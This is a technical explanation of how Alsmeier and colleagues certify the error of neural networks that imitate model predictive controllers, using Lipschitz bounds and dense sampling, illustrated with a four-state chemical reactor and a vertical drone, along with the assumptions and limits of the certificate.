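A non-linear MPC has no exact MILP encoding in general. Alsmeier and colleagues instead combine samples with limits on how much both controllers can change between them. Suppose the network's error is at most ε_D at every training state, and let x* be a training state near x. By the triangle inequality, the error at x is at most the sum of three amounts:

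- the change in the MPC's action between x and x*, at most L_MPC·‖x − x*‖
- the network's error at x*, at most ε_D
- the change in the network's action between x* and x, at most L_NN·‖x − x*‖.

The total is at most ε if every state has a training state within

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_MPC + L_NN).

In the running example with c = 1, suppose the slope of the MPC law is at most 1.2 and that of the network is at most 1.3. With ε = 0.05 and ε_D = 0.01, δ is 0.016, so 63 evenly spaced training states cover the region.

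An earlier version of the method, by Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, already linked the density of the data to the error. The 2026 paper extends it to MPC laws that have no single Lipschitz constant over the whole region. The main examples of the three ways to certify the error compare as follows:

| | Random trajectories | Exact optimization | Dense sampling |
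|---|---|---|---|
| System | Reactor, 2 states | Power converter, 2 states | Reactor, 4 states |
| MPC law | Any | Piecewise affine | Smooth in pieces |
| Tolerated error, as a share of the action's range | 0.26% | 10% | 10% |
| States covered | At least 99% of random starting states, with 99% confidence | Every state with an MPC solution | Almost every state with an MPC solution, if the constants are right |

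### The four-state reactor

The reactor studied by Alsmeier and colleagues contains four substances. The controller keeps every concentration between 0.05 and 0.45 moles per litre by adjusting the feed concentration of one substance between 1.00 and 1.50. It acts every half minute and plans ten steps ahead. The design uses ε = 0.05 and allows for a random disturbance of up to 0.001 per step.

They estimated L = 1.11 and L_u = 0.05. At step 9, the last constrained step of the plan, the margin is 0.0496. The plan must therefore keep the concentrations between about 0.10 and 0.40, which removes a quarter of their range.

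To find the states where the MPC has a solution, they tested a grid with 21 values for each concentration. The MPC had a solution at 60,626 of the 194,481 grid points. They then measured the slope of the MPC law at 10,000 points, and the largest slope was 3.1531.

The network has three hidden layers with 32 units each. Multiplying the norms of its weight matrices by the largest slopes of its activation functions gives an upper bound on L_NN. Whenever a training step pushed this product above 3.5, the program scaled all the weight matrices down by the same factor. With ε_D = 0.01, the sampling radius is 0.04/(3.1531 + 3.5) = 0.0060.

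Covering the estimated region at this density took 6,417,883 samples, each requiring an MPC solution. At the average solution time reported below, computing these solutions takes about 37 hours on a single processor thread. After training, the largest error at any of these samples was 0.0014, well below the permitted 0.01.

Alsmeier and colleagues then simulated 160 steps from each of 100 new starting states, including some near the edge of the region. Neither controller violated a constraint, and every state stayed inside the estimated region.

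| | MPC | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean computation time | 20.73 ms | 0.59 ms |
| Longest computation time | 85.79 ms | 1.85 ms |
| Mean error in the action | – | 4.76 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Largest error in the action | – | 8.62 × 10⁻⁴ |

The network was about 35 times faster than MPC on average. This reactor does not need the extra speed, since even the slowest MPC solution took less than a tenth of a second and the controller acts every 30 seconds. The speed would help with faster systems or cheaper hardware.

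The largest observed error was 58 times smaller than the MPC's tolerance. A smaller ε would therefore have been realistic and left more of the concentration range available, but certifying it would have required more data. With ε = 0.02 and the same ε_D, the sampling radius would shrink to a quarter of its size, so covering four dimensions would take 4⁴ = 256 times as many samples.

### What the certificate depends on

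The proof requires an upper bound on the MPC law's slope, but 3.1531 is only the largest value found at 10,000 points. Because the network fits its training data much better than required, the bound of 0.05 still holds if the true constant is up to about 4.6, which is 45% higher than the estimate. The samples could still have missed a narrow region with a steeper slope. The constants L and L_u, which determine how far the MPC tightens its limits, are also numerical estimates.

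The region is an estimate from a grid whose points are 0.02 apart. The denser training grid keeps only the points that pass a membership check for this region. The check may remove the grid point nearest to a state near the edge, which could leave no sample within the sampling radius of that state. An engineer can avoid this by also keeping points slightly outside the region where the MPC has a solution.

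A calculation from the published figures suggests that the reactor's terminal regions do not meet the theorem's conditions. The smaller region contains the states where the terminal cost V is at most 0.10. To leave a large enough gap, the larger region would have to include states with V up to at least 0.18. The terminal law would then need to lower V from 0.18 to 0.10 in one half-minute step. For disturbances along the reactor's slowest mode, which decays by only about 5% per step, no permitted feed lowers V by more than about a fifth in that time. The condition is not necessary for safety, and the simulations showed no problem, but recursive feasibility remains unproved for this reactor until someone finds terminal regions that meet the conditions.

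Even with exact constants, the theorem covers only almost all states. An MPC law can have kinks or jumps where the active constraints change. The proof requires that these places have zero volume and that the system has random noise with a continuous distribution, so the state lands on one of them with probability zero.

The theorem also requires a training state in the same smooth piece of the MPC law. A dense grid does not ensure this, because a piece can be thinner than the grid spacing. The condition hardly matters at a kink, where the action is still continuous and the larger of the two slopes bounds its change. It is necessary at a jump; for example, an MPC may steer left around an obstacle from one state and right from a state just beside it.

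Adding more samples cannot overcome large jumps. A continuous network has nearly the same output on both sides of a jump, so its error on at least one side is at least about half the jump's size. The method therefore works only if no jump exceeds 2ε, which is 0.1 in the reactor example, or a fifth of the feed's range. A larger jump would show up during training, because a network within its Lipschitz limit could not fit the dense samples on both sides.

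### Dimension and horizon

Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows as (R/δ)ⁿ for n states, where R is the width of the region. By this formula, adding a fifth concentration with the same range would multiply the number of samples by about 67, to more than 400 million. At 20.73 milliseconds per MPC solution, collecting them would take over three months on one processor thread. The network's running time does not depend on the number of samples. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest dividing the region into parts with separate Lipschitz constants, so that only the steep parts need dense samples, or sampling mainly along the trajectories that the system follows.

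A longer horizon also leaves less room for the plan. Their second example is a drone that moves vertically, with a horizon of 30 steps and a tolerated error of 3 newtons in a thrust range of 60. Since L = 1.05, the margin at step 29 is 9.4, which reduces the permitted altitude range by 31% and the permitted velocity range by 37%. They chose 30 steps as a compromise between looking further ahead and keeping enough room for the plan.

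Part of this loss comes from the Lipschitz constant rather than the drone itself. If we ignore air resistance, which is tiny here, and add up the effects of the worst thrust errors and disturbances directly, the deviation after 29 steps is only about 5.4. Using the constant means assuming that every deviation grows by 5% per step in every direction, whereas an error in the drone's velocity makes its altitude drift at a steady rate. An engineer can recover some of the lost range by calculating the margins from the actual model. Alsmeier and colleagues also mention adding feedback to the predictions, but note that this helps only if it can be shown to shrink the deviations, which their present theory does not establish.
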